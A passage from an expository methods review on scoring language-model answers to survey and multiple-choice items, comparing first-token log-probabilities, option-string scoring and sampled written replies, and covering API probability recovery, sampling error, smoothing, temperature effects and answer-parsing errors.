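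The gap was larger still for Gemma 7B. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that it scored 50.8% on MMLU by text and 30.2% by first token, when guessing would score 25%. Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", so the letter was its third token. Llama2 models began with a token for a blank space, so the letter was their second. Reading the letter from those positions made the results slightly more stable when the researchers altered the questions, but still less stable than the text answers. Mistral's second version usually started with the letter, and its two scores nearly matched.

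These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones are often better at following a format, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for current models. Log-probabilities and written answers can still disagree when a model begins its response with something other than the answer.

### A refusal has no letter

In the immigration example, 30% of the replies are refusals, but first-token scoring still divides all of the model's answers among A, B and C. Any method that scores only the options will do this, because one option always scores as more probable than the others.

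Wang and colleagues found that Llama2-Chat 7B refused to answer opinion questions in 51.4% of cases, while the 70B model refused in under 10%. Refusals explained an important part of the disagreement between first-token scoring and written answers, but not all of it. Wang and colleagues also found that the 7B model refused all 895 questions in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios". Its written answers therefore got none of them right, while first-token scoring still produced an answer to score for every question.

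Pew's questions included a "Refused" option, and the researchers also counted it as an answer in first-token scoring. This detects a refusal when the model picks the letter for "Refused". But a model that begins "I don't have personal opinions" puts its probability on "I" and may give the "Refused" letter very little. How to count such replies is a separate decision, but scoring only the option letters does not detect them.

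### Length and spelling

Option-string scoring is also affected by preambles, because it measures how likely the reply is to begin with the option. Its result further depends on whether the researcher divides the log-probability by the option's length, which helps on some items and hurts on others.

Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 open-weight models on 1,444 pairs of sentences, one in standard Ukrainian and one with an error. A model got a pair right if it gave the standard sentence a higher probability. The models did worst on forms of address, choosing the correct form in only 15.3% of pairs. Standard Ukrainian changes a name when the speaker calls to someone, so Oleh becomes "Olezhe". The correct form is about half a token longer on average, and dividing each sentence's log-probability by its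 number of tokens raised accuracy to 32.3%.

The same division lowered accuracy on all five other kinds of grammar in the test. On phrases wrongly carried over from Russian, accuracy fell from 77.3% to 64.9%. Researchers can measure a correction's effect on accuracy when a test has an answer key, but opinion items have none, so the data can't show whether a correction should raise the score of "Neither agree nor disagree" relative to "Agree".

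Length can also flatten a distribution without changing which option wins. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) scores complete options such as "A. Strongly agree" by their inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.8 and "B" has 0.1, each option is four tokens long, and the three tokens after the letter are certain because the model is copying them from the question. First-token scoring gives A a share of 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%. The geometric means are the fourth roots of 0.8 and 0.1, which are 0.95 and 0.56, so A still wins, but its share falls to 63%, which makes a clear preference look weak.

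Log-probabilities also depend on which version of the answer letter is looked up. Many models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different tokens, and some put most of the probability on the version with the space. Shen and colleagues found that switching between the two could change a model's answer on more than half of the questions. They counted both versions in their main experiments. Text scoring avoids this problem because a reader or parser gets the same letter either way.

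### The text before the answer

The probability a model assigns to a token depends on the text before it. Wang and colleagues showed this by accident when they used a prompt containing a sample question with the answer "C". Llama2-Chat 70B then chose C by first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when it had a strict instruction and no sample. Its written answers to the same prompt were more evenly spread. When the researchers changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token choices and the written answers shifted towards A and B. A sample answer meant to show the format can therefore also influence which option the model chooses, and no sample answer is neutral on an opinion item.

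Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, isolated this effect by holding the answer fixed. They had five open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer questions from four datasets by writing a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then computed the probability each model assigned to that same guess after different texts, including just the question and the word "Answer:", and the full prompt that had originally produced the guess.

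The average token probability of the guesses was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt. The answers, the questions and the models were the same. The change also affected the comparison that such studies usually want to make, which is whether token probabilities or verbalised probabilities are the better guide to correctness. Kim and Kang used two measures:

- Expected calibration error is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The two kinds of confidence differed on it by 0.304 on average with the bare question, and changing the preceding text moved that difference by 0.287.
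- AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing. Token probabilities scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the full prompt, while verbalised probabilities stayed at 0.702.

Written probabilities had a better AUROC than log-probabilities with the bare question, but a worse one with the full prompt. On each measure, switching prompts clearly changed which method did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

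Most of the AUROC effect came from the instruction. Adding a request for only a short guess, without mentioning confidence, closed the gap between the two methods. This is reassuring for forced-choice items, which normally include such an instruction. When Kim and Kang gave the models options and asked for a letter, the effect on calibration error was 0.057 or less for four of the five models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it was 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other. These results concern factual questions, where confidence means confidence in being correct. No comparable experiment has fixed a model's answer to a values item and varied the surrounding text.

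#### The chat template

Before an instruction-tuned model receives a question, software wraps it in a chat template, which adds markers showing where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Some templates also add instructions. Kim and Kang note that the Qwen2.5 template describes the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant created by Alibaba Cloud. The template for Ministral-3 adds a long default instruction, while those for Llama-3 and Mistral-7B add none.

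If a researcher computes probabilities from the bare question but gets written replies through a chat program that applies the chat template, the two methods disagree partly because the model received different inputs. Even with the template in place, the researcher has to decide where the answer starts. The letter comes first in the reply if "Answer:" is in the user's message, but follows a space if "Answer:" begins the model's reply, and these two forms of the letter may be different tokens.

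In Kim and Kang's experiment, moving "Answer:" across this boundary changed the average AUROC gap only from 0.134 to 0.153. Other details of the template can matter more, as Chen and colleagues found when they used the reasoning template but closed the reasoning before it began.

#### Reasoning before the answer

A model that reasons first writes even more text before its answer. A letter's probability at the start of the reply therefore applies only to an answer given without reasoning.

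Reading the letter's probability after the model has reasoned brings a different problem. Suppose that 60% of a model's possible trains of thought on the immigration item end by favouring A and 40% by favouring B, and that the model then writes the matching letter with a probability of 0.99. A researcher who samples one train of thought will find 0.99 for A or 0.99 for B, and can see the 60:40 split only by taking many samples. This may partly explain why Qwen became more confident when Chen and colleagues switched on its reasoning, since little uncertainty about the letter remains once the reasoning has reached a conclusion.

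### Which method gives steadier answers?

There is more reason to trust a method if it gives the same answer however the researcher arranges the question. Wang and colleagues changed the order of the options and found that written answers were steadier than first-token answers in five of their six models. For Llama2-Chat 7B with the loosest instruction, the entropy across ten orders was 1.19 for first-token answers and 0.41 for written answers, where zero means the same answer every time.

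However, this figure makes text scoring look more consistent than it is, because a refusal counts as an answer. A model that refuses a question in all ten orders appears perfectly consistent. The 7B model refused about half the time, so refusals probably account for part of its advantage.

*Look at the Text* reduces this worry because it found the same pattern on MMLU for Gemma, which rarely answered outside the options. When the options were shuffled, Gemma's answers had an entropy of 0.87 by first token and 0.56 by text. For Mistral, whose first-token and text answers rarely disagreed, both figures were 0.52. The text answers were more stable mainly where the first token poorly predicted the written answer.

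On questions about values, the advantage is less clear. Shen and colleagues put 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs, to instruction-tuned models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared first-token scoring, option-string scoring and ten written replies at temperature 1. To see how stable each was, they varied the prompt in three ways:

- a plain instruction
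- the same instruction with the reply already begun, using the words "Certainly! I would select option"
- a worked example about which animal lives in water

They also reversed the order of the options and replaced the letters with numbers. All three methods gave considerably different answers under these changes, although option-string scoring changed least and larger models were more stable. In the Llama and Qwen families, text answers did better than first-token answers when the options changed, but neither was consistently better across prompts.

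Part of that last result may come from the flattening described above. Shen and colleagues measured shifts in the whole distribution as well as changes in the chosen answer, and flatter distributions have less room to shift. They note that a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but useless. Flattening cannot explain why the chosen answer also changed less often under option-string scoring in Bloomz, Falcon and Mistral, so option-string scoring may have some real advantage for those models.

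*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports a similar result for World Values Survey items with Llama 3, Mistral 2, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5. Conclusions about how closely the models matched people changed with the prompt, decoding method and metric. Text scoring therefore does not guarantee a stable answer on values, even though it avoids several of the faults of first-token scoring.

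### When do the two methods agree?

The formula at the start of this section also limits how large the gap can be. If m is the options' total first-token probability, and every reply that begins with an option letter keeps to that option, then an option's renormalised share can differ from its share of the written replies by at most 1 − m. In the immigration example, m is 0.15, so the limit is 85 points and a large gap is still possible. If m were 0.98, the limit would be 2 points.

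This holds only if both methods use the same prompt, template and reasoning setting, and the researcher counts every spelling of each letter and samples replies at temperature 1. If a study compares the most probable letter with a sampled reply, the two can differ on many items even when m is 1, as with Bean and colleagues' two scores for Llama 3.1.

Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025), in *MORABLES*, found close agreement between models' written answers and their log-probabilities. Their benchmark asks models to choose the moral of a fable from five options. For 100 fables, in three runs at temperature 1, they compared the letter each model generated with the letter that had the highest log-probability. Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.0% by generated letter and 71.0% by log-probability, while GPT-4o scored 83.0% and 81.5%. The ranges around the scores overlapped, and they concluded that either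 method was valid.

The test, though, counted only the first generated token as the "text", so both methods used the same distribution, one sampling from it and the other taking its most probable letter. It would have missed any answer that came after a preamble. The result suggests that these two models usually put most of their probability on one letter, but it does not show whether a full written reply would have agreed. The test also compared accuracy, which can match even when individual answers differ, as with Mistral.

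*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) provides better evidence of agreement because it uses opinion items and lets the model write freely. The researchers put each OpinionsQA question to OLMo-7B 100 times and compared the options it chose with its log-probabilities. The average Wasserstein distance between the two distributions was 0.034. This distance measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other, so a small value means they are nearly the same. The researchers checked only one model, which they picked because it did best on these questions. The result shows that log-probabilities can stand in for written answers on opinion items, but each new model and prompt needs its own check.

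In the Ukrainian study, Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the probabilities each model gave to two sentences. They also showed the model both sentences, labelled A and B, and asked which was standard Ukrainian, repeating the question with the order swapped. Ten of the 19 models chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than 5% of the pairs, because they nearly always picked the same letter. Only four models were consistent enough for the researchers to compare the two methods, and three of these showed no significant difference. The fourth, the tuned Gemma 3 4B, scored higher with sentence probabilities.

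The study also took its answers to the direct question from the log-probabilities of the letters, so it compares two uses of probability and contains no written replies.

### Which score is the right one?

Some researchers hold that probabilities reveal a disposition that written answers can hide. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) argues that probabilities show how the model scores possible texts, so researchers need not rely on the model's judgement about itself. It also cites evidence that probabilities are less sensitive than written answers to small changes in the prompt. Babarytskyi and colleagues cite Hu and Levy, who showed that asking a model directly about English grammar reveals less of what it knows than its sentence probabilities do.

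Probabilities also show the answers a model is less likely to give. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compares a model's whole probability distribution over a survey item's options with the distribution of human answers. A few written replies can miss most of the model's distribution. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting.

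Wang and colleagues take the opposite view. People who use a model read its text, so a measure that misrepresents the text doesn't describe how the model behaves with them. If a model refuses to say whether immigration should rise, the refusal is its answer, and a preference computed from the probabilities of letters it almost never writes first has no effect on anyone. They advise researchers to inspect the written answer directly.

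The two sides are partly discussing different probabilities, so one can accept both the defence of sentence probabilities and the criticism of option-letter probabilities. The strongest evidence for a hidden disposition concerns the probabilities of natural sentences. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires* likewise scores candidate responses to realistic situations, and contrasts the results with those of standard questionnaires. Wang and colleagues criticise the probability of an option letter at the start of a reply. This measure is artificial, and it depends on whether the model tends to open with "Sure", on the order of the options and on the example in the prompt.

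A model's letter log-probabilities can still carry information that its written answer loses. In the Ukrainian study, the untuned Gemma 3 12B chose the same sentence in both orders on only 19% of the pairs, yet it was right on 84.6% when the researchers averaged its letter log-probabilities over the two orders. A preference for one position pushes towards the correct sentence in one order and away from it in the other, so it cancels in the average, and a model that responded to nothing else would score about 50%. The probabilities evidently contained some information about the sentences that the top letter alone did not show, so the researchers seem too harsh in treating the result as a product of position preference.

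It is harder to establish whether the same is true of values, because there is no answer key. A real disposition should at least stay the same when the options are reordered, but the first-token answers of Llama2-Chat 7B, which refused so often, changed a great deal. A real disposition should also predict the model's other judgments. To test this, Shen and colleagues described everyday situations, such as a spouse who wants elderly parents to move in, and asked each model to rate two possible actions. A model whose survey answers put family first should give a higher rating to offering the parents a room.

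The link was weak with every scoring method. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, and some smaller models showed no correlation or a negative one. Scoring the written answers gave somewhat higher correlations for two Qwen models, at around 0.4, but not across all models. The ratings were also answers to questions, so this was not a direct test of what the models would do. Still, the results give little support to the idea that token probabilities reveal deeper values that written answers miss.

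When Shen and colleagues told the models which country to answer for, the answers usually moved closer to that country's survey results, and in most models first-token scoring showed the largest movement. In Falcon, Mistral and some of the larger models, the written answers moved less. The researchers take this to mean that text fails to capture a change in the model's underlying behaviour. Someone who cares about users would instead conclude that naming a country changes what the model writes less than its probabilities suggest.

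Written answers are the better measure of what people encounter when they ask a model a question. Letter probabilities are a convenient substitute only where someone has checked that they match the written answers. There is a stronger case for using the probabilities of full, natural responses to measure what a model has learned, but researchers need some evidence that these probabilities predict other behaviour before calling them values. API-only models rarely allow researchers to measure the probabilities of full responses.

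## Can missing probabilities be recovered through an API?

Researchers can recover some of the probabilities an API leaves out. Some services list the most likely tokens with their probabilities, and any option missing from the list can be no more likely than the lowest one on it. If a service returns only text, researchers can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Both methods can give good estimates for likely options, but neither shows how rare an unlikely option is. This is a problem for studies that use log-odds or fit a scale of preferences.

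### What a list of top tokens shows

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, faced this problem when building OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 Pew survey questions. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. At the time, OpenAI's API returned at most 100 log-probabilities and AI21's at most 10. For each question, they rescaled the probabilities of all option letters except "Refused" to add up to 1. They calculated refusals separately, as the "Refused" letter's share of the total probability across all option letters.

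When a letter was missing from the list, they relied on two facts:

- All the probabilities add up to 1, so the letter can have no more than what the listed tokens leave over.
- The list holds the most likely tokens, so the letter can be no more likely than the last token on it.

Each fact gives a ceiling, and the smaller ceiling is the value they used:

assigned probability = min(1 − sum of the listed probabilities, lowest listed probability)

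The true value may be anywhere between zero and this upper bound, because the leftover probability also covers every other unlisted token.

Suppose an API lists 20 tokens for the immigration item. "A" has probability 0.60, "B" has 0.30, and "C" is missing. The last listed token has 0.004, and the whole list adds up to 0.97, which leaves 0.03 for all other tokens. The rule gives C the smaller of 0.004 and 0.03, so A's share after rescaling is 66.4%. If C's true probability were zero, A's share would be 66.7%, so the uncertainty about C hardly matters here.

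It matters more when the model usually opens with "Sure" or "I". Suppose "B" is the only letter on the list, with 0.02, and the last token again has 0.004. The rule gives A and C 0.004 each, so B's share is 71%. If the true probabilities of A and C are both zero, B's share is 100%. The ceiling is the same as before, but rescaling magnifies the error because the letters have so little probability in total. Santurkar and colleagues therefore checked the total probability of the answer options. It averaged at least 30% for every model, and was notably higher for those tuned with human feedback.

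A longer list also puts a lower limit on how likely a missing token can be. If a list has k tokens, a missing token can have a probability of at most 1/(k + 1), since the k listed tokens are each at least as likely. That limit is 1% for a list of 100, 4.8% for 20, 9.1% for 10 and 16.7% for 5. In the worst case, the OpinionQA scores could therefore be much less precise for AI21's models than for OpenAI's.

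When several options are missing, each ceiling still holds separately, but the options can't all reach their ceilings at once. If the leftover is 0.004 and two options are missing, the rule may give each a ceiling of 0.004, even though they share only 0.004 between them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) instead divides the leftover equally among the missing options and caps each share at the probability of the least likely listed option. As the paper acknowledges, an equal share is not a bound. One option could have all of the 0.004 and the other none.

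Some researchers prefer not to estimate missing probabilities. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) adds up the probabilities of the valid answers in a list of five tokens. If the total is below 0.90, it excludes the case from any analysis that needs the full distribution. This avoids invented numbers, but the remaining data can make models look more decided than they are, because cases where a model spreads its probability over many answers are more likely to be excluded.

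The same paper addresses a problem with numerical scales. Some models write numbers one digit at a time, so on a scale from 1 to 10 the token "1" may be a complete answer or the start of "10". The paper counts a single digit as the answer only when the next token ends the reply. For longer numbers, it multiplies the probability of the first digit by that of the second digit given the first. An API normally lists candidates for the second token only after the first token the model wrote, so one call may not cover every number.

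Researchers can also make missing probabilities less likely. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) suggests fixing the beginning of the reply so that a letter is more likely to come next, then reading the probabilities at that point. The API has to allow this, and it doesn't always work, as the earlier result for Mistral-7B-Instruct showed. Sometimes the probabilities researchers need are already available. Marcuzzo and colleagues found that the option labels were consistently among the 20 listed tokens for GPT-4o's answers about fables.

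### Estimating a probability from repeated answers

Without any token probabilities, researchers can sample. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, define a model's probability of choosing an action as the total probability of every reply that expresses that choice. Nobody can list all those replies, so they draw n of them, map each one to an option and count:

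estimated probability = replies that choose the option / n

The standard error of an estimate from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability. For an option near 50%, 100 samples give a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is often good enough. Rare options are harder to estimate because they may never appear in the samples. For an option with a probability of 0.02, the chance of this is 0.98ⁿ.

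| Samples from one prompt | Standard error (points) | Chance of never seeing the option | 95% upper limit if it never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 90% | 45% |
| 10 | 4.4 | 82% | 26% |
| 60 | 1.8 | 30% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.8 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The last column shows what a researcher can conclude from a count of zero. With ten samples, an option with a true probability of 26% would still be missing 5% of the time, so a count of zero rules out very little. Putting an estimate of zero into the standard error formula gives an error of zero, which is badly misleading.

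If a token never appears in 60 samples, the upper limit on its probability is about the same as the worst-case limit for a token missing from a list of the 20 most likely tokens. Getting that list takes a single API call.

A few samples per item are more useful when a study has many items. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimated how likely OLMo-7B was to continue 3 million passages with their actual next token. It reports a correlation of 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The method mainly needed to rank the probabilities correctly. With one sample, each estimate can only be 0 or 1, so these correlations don't measure precision on a single item.

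### What a zero count does to a preference scale

Many analyses convert probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). An option with a probability of 0.02 has log-odds of −3.89. Ten samples can't give an estimate close to that, because the estimate is −2.20 if the option appears once and minus infinity if it never appears.

Smoothing avoids the infinity by adding a small amount to each count. A common choice for two options is to add 0.5 to both:

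smoothed probability = (hits + 0.5) / (n + 1)

Adding 0.5 to the counts of both hits and misses turns zero hits in ten samples into an estimated probability of 4.5%, with log-odds of −3.04. Zero hits in 60 samples become 0.8%, with log-odds of −4.80. Two identical models could therefore differ by 1.8 in log-odds only because a researcher sampled one more often. Adding 1 instead of 0.5 would change both values.

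Estimating probabilities from samples can create a false difference between open-weight and API-only models. Suppose two copies of a model, one open-weight and one API-only, each choose an option with a probability of 0.0001. Reading that probability directly from the open-weight copy gives log-odds of −9.21. A smoothed estimate from ten samples of the API-only copy can't go below −3.04, so its preference against the option appears much weaker.

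The same problem affects scales built from pairwise choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome a utility with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model prefers x in 95% of replies, the fraction inside the brackets is 1.64. At 98% it is 2.05, and at 100% it is infinite. Other comparisons can keep the gap between the scores of x and y finite if, for example, x sometimes loses to a third outcome that sometimes loses to y. If an outcome wins every comparison, the counts put no upper limit on its score, so without smoothing or a penalty on large values, the fitted score depends on when the software stops.

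Mazeika and colleagues chose comparisons in a way that should reduce this problem. After a random first round, they favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. Closely matched pairs are more likely to produce split answers, which contain more information about the gap in utility than unanimous ones.

A zero count may also reflect the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $3,000 or a car, it chose "A" whichever option came first. Sampling one order would make this look like a unanimous preference, while averaging both orders gives 50:50. GPT-4o consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They conclude that models pick a fixed letter to express indifference. They also found that averaging the orders helped the fitted utilities predict held-out choices. This supports averaging, although a simple letter bias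 that matters only when the options are close could produce the same results.

### Which distribution do the samples come from?

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities may approximate how often each answer would appear over many identical queries. This approximation holds only if the software samples from the probabilities unchanged, with a temperature of 1 and no truncation.

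Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two one-token answers to the power 1/T. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. For example, top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches p, then rescales them. The table shows how these settings affect an option with a probability of 0.02 when the other option has a probability of 0.98.

| Sampling setting | Long-run share of the rarer option | Chance that 60 samples miss it |
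|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 2% | 30% |
| Temperature 0.7, no truncation | 0.4% | 79% |
| Temperature 0.5, no truncation | 0.04% | 98% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

More samples only give a more precise estimate of the altered distribution. Under the last setting, even a million samples would not contain the rarer option.

If a provider fixes the temperature and publishes it, a researcher can undo its effect on one-token answers by multiplying the log-odds by the temperature. This doesn't work for longer replies, because the temperature affects the choice of every token. No correction can recover the probability of an option that truncation has removed. If the provider keeps its settings secret, a researcher can't reproduce them with an open-weight model.

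Mazeika and colleagues tested whether temperature affected their results. The average utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, and for GPT-4o the number of samples made more difference than temperature. This is good evidence that the relative positions of the outcomes are stable, but not that the choice shares are, because rescaling the utilities doesn't change their correlation. For example, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of every one-token choice, but the old and new log-odds still correlate perfectly.

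If the API-only model reasons before answering, taking more samples will not make the share of samples giving each answer match the first-token probability from an open-weight model that answers without reasoning.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, switched off reasoning in newer models so that all 22 models answered under similar conditions. In a separate test, switching it on made only marginal differences. Reasoning may matter more in other tasks, since it raised Qwen's accuracy by more than five points in System1-Arena.

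### How studies of values have sampled

Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models (12 open-weight and 16 API-only) on moral scenarios with two possible actions each. They presented each scenario in six forms, combining three question wordings with both orders of the actions. Sauter and Schirmer reused this design to test whether changes in context, such as making the victim a relative, lead models to break moral rules more often. *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used fewer samples to test models that read images.

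| Study | Forms of each question | Samples per form | Total per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherrer and colleagues, 680 ambiguous scenarios | 3 wordings × 2 orders | 10 | 60 |
| Scherrer and colleagues, 687 clear scenarios | 3 wordings × 2 orders | 5 | 30 |
| Mazeika and colleagues, most experiments | 2 orders | 10 | 20, if each order counts as a prompt |
| Sauter and Schirmer | 3 wordings × 2 orders | 10 | 60 |
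| Yan and colleagues | 1, with options in random order | 5 | 5 |

All four studies used a temperature of 1. Scherrer and colleagues sampled even from the open-weight models, whose probabilities they could have read directly. On the ambiguous scenarios, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed closely, with correlations of at least 0.75 between each pair. None of these models correlated above 0.28 with any model in a second group, which contained all the open-weight models in the analysis and two API-only models from AI21. Differences in scoring method can't explain that split, because every model went through the same procedure.

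The estimates still depend on how researchers handle invalid replies. Scherrer and colleagues dropped them, and if a model gave no valid reply to one form of a question, they recorded a probability of 0.5. A model that never gives a valid reply therefore gets the same score as one that chooses each option half the time.

Sixty samples across six forms also differ from 60 samples of one prompt. Each action comes first in half the forms, so a model that always picks the first action will choose each one 30 times, about as often as a model that picks at random. Scherrer and colleagues therefore measured both how much the answers changed between forms and how uncertain the model was within each form. The uncertainty measure is fairly rough because it uses only ten samples per form.

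In Sauter and Schirmer's study, 60 samples per scenario are enough to support claims about average shifts, but claims about a particular dilemma would need many more. Most changes in context made the rule-breaking action 5 to 15 percentage points more likely on average. If a model chooses that action about a quarter of the time, the standard error of the change in one scenario is about 8 points, so many individual shifts could be noise. Averaging over the 269 scenarios with an added mention of good consequences reduces the standard error to about half a point.

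With five samples, even the preferred option is uncertain. Yan and colleagues take the most frequent answer as the model's preference. If a model chooses one of two responses 60% of the time, the other response will be more frequent in a set of five samples 32% of the time. Results for single items are therefore unreliable, although much of the noise averages out over the benchmark's 4,640 questions.

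### When every sample gives the same answer

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that repeated sampling can produce almost no variety. They asked Llama-3.3-70B where a traveller leaving Indianapolis would fly, with 300 US airports to choose from. All 300 replies named Chicago O'Hare at a temperature of 0.2. When the temperature was 1, O'Hare was named in 97% of replies and Midway, Chicago's other airport, in 3%.

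Huang and colleagues then asked the same model to write out a probability for each destination. A single reply covered about 35 airports, and at a temperature of 1 the top five held only 46% of the probability. The sampled and written distributions were 0.61 apart on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). They conclude that repeated choices show only the destination the model would pick, while the written probabilities express its beliefs about all of them. They used written distributions for the rest of the study.

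The sampled result may still be accurate. With 300 replies, the standard error on O'Hare's 97% is about one percentage point. No reply named an airport outside Chicago, so the combined probability of those airports is very likely below 1%. The written distribution doesn't describe how often the model would choose each destination, though it may be more useful for simulating a varied population of travellers.

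Llama-3.3-70B has open weights, so a direct check is possible. Huang and colleagues estimate that calculating the probability of every airport would take 300 to 900 runs of the model per distribution, too many for their full study. For this one prompt, it would have taken roughly as much computation as the 300 sampled replies.

Answers to opinion questions can be just as concentrated even when researchers read the probabilities directly. Santurkar and colleagues report that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Collecting more replies from such a model would not reveal a wider range of opinions.

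If a model chooses honesty over kindness in all 300 sampled replies, it probably chooses kindness less than 1% of the time under the same settings. But 300 replies are too few to tell whether the true rate is one in 200 or one in a million.

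## What happens when an answer is there but not in the expected format?

Counting sampled answers only works if a program can find the choice in each reply. Researchers usually use a parser built from regular expressions (regexes), which are patterns to search for in the text. An extraction failure occurs when a reply contains a choice but the parser misses it or reads the wrong one.

### Four replies and one parser

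MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 14,000 exam questions with ten options each, comes with a typical parser. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, describe its rules, which the program tries in order until one matches:

1. "answer is" followed by an option letter
2. "answer:" followed by an option letter
3. the last option letter that stands on its own anywhere in the reply
4. a random option

The table applies a three-letter version of these rules to the earlier item on whether a country should admit (A) more immigrants, (B) fewer or (C) about as many as now. The answer in all four replies is B.

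| Reply | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is B." | Reads B | Not needed | Not needed | B |
| "The answer is **B**." | Misses | Misses | Reads B | B |
| "B. Services are too stretched for A." | Misses | Misses | Misreads as A | A |
| "The country should admit fewer." | Misses | Misses | Misses | Random |

Chat models often format their replies in Markdown, which marks bold text with two asterisks on each side. In the second reply, an asterisk follows "answer is", so rule 1 fails, but rule 3 still finds the letter. The third reply names the rejected option last, so the program records that option instead of the one the model chose. The fourth reply uses the option's words without its letter, so the program guesses and is right a third of the time. If that reply began "A country this small", rule 3 would mistake the article for option A. On a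 ten-option item, it can also mistake the pronoun "I" for option I.

Missed answers show up in the failure rate if the program counts the replies that no rule could read, but misread answers look like successes. More tolerant rules can therefore lower the failure rate without improving the data. With rule 1 alone, the parser would read one of the four replies correctly and report three failures. With the full chain, it reads two correctly, misreads one, guesses one, and records an answer for all four.

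The two errors also distort preferences differently. Suppose a model chooses B in a share p of its replies to a two-option item, and the parser swaps the options in a share e of them:

recorded share of B = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If a model chooses one option 80% of the time and the parser misreads 25% of all answers as the opposite choice, the recorded share is 65%, so misreading makes a clear preference look weaker. Missed answers don't change the shares if the researcher drops them and the parser misses both options at the same rate. But if 60 replies out of 100 give a bare "A", 40 explain a choice of B at length, and the parser misses half of the long ones, dropping the missed replies raises A's share from 60% to 75%.

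### How far can a parser move a ranking?

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 36 open-weight models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The models answered questions from 15 benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice, and had to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. On the multiple-choice questions, a regex extracted what followed those words, and the answer counted as correct only if it matched the key exactly.

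To find out what the models had really answered, the researchers had another model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, compare each reply with the correct answer. Its judgments matched 97.5% of 3,212 labels from 11 people. The next table shows how much some of the regex's multiple-choice scores differed from Nemotron's. Rank changes are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Change in accuracy (points) | From replies the regex could not parse | From mismatches after parsing | Change in rank among 36 |
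|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | −20.8 | 0.0 | −20.8 | Down 2.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | Up 3.5 |
| Qwen-3 14B | −19.3 | −0.7 | −18.6 | Down 13.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | Down 17.6 |
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | Down 6.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | Up 1.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | Up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | Up 4.7 |

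Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places, but hardly any of its loss came from replies the regex could not parse. On MMLU, the regex failed on only 0.1% of the model's replies but understated its accuracy by 27.9 points. Monitoring only the failure rate would not have revealed this error. Gemma-3 4B rose six places with almost no change in its own score, because the regex lowered other models' scores.

Even a trivial difference in format can cause a mismatch. "Final answer: B) fewer" fails an exact comparison with "B" unless the program cleans it up first. When there is an answer key, the program marks the reply wrong without flagging the format problem. On an opinion item, it has to assign the reply to an option, so a reply that fits none of them should at least produce an error. Fewer format failures may therefore go unnoticed on opinion items, provided that researchers count the replies that fit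 no option.

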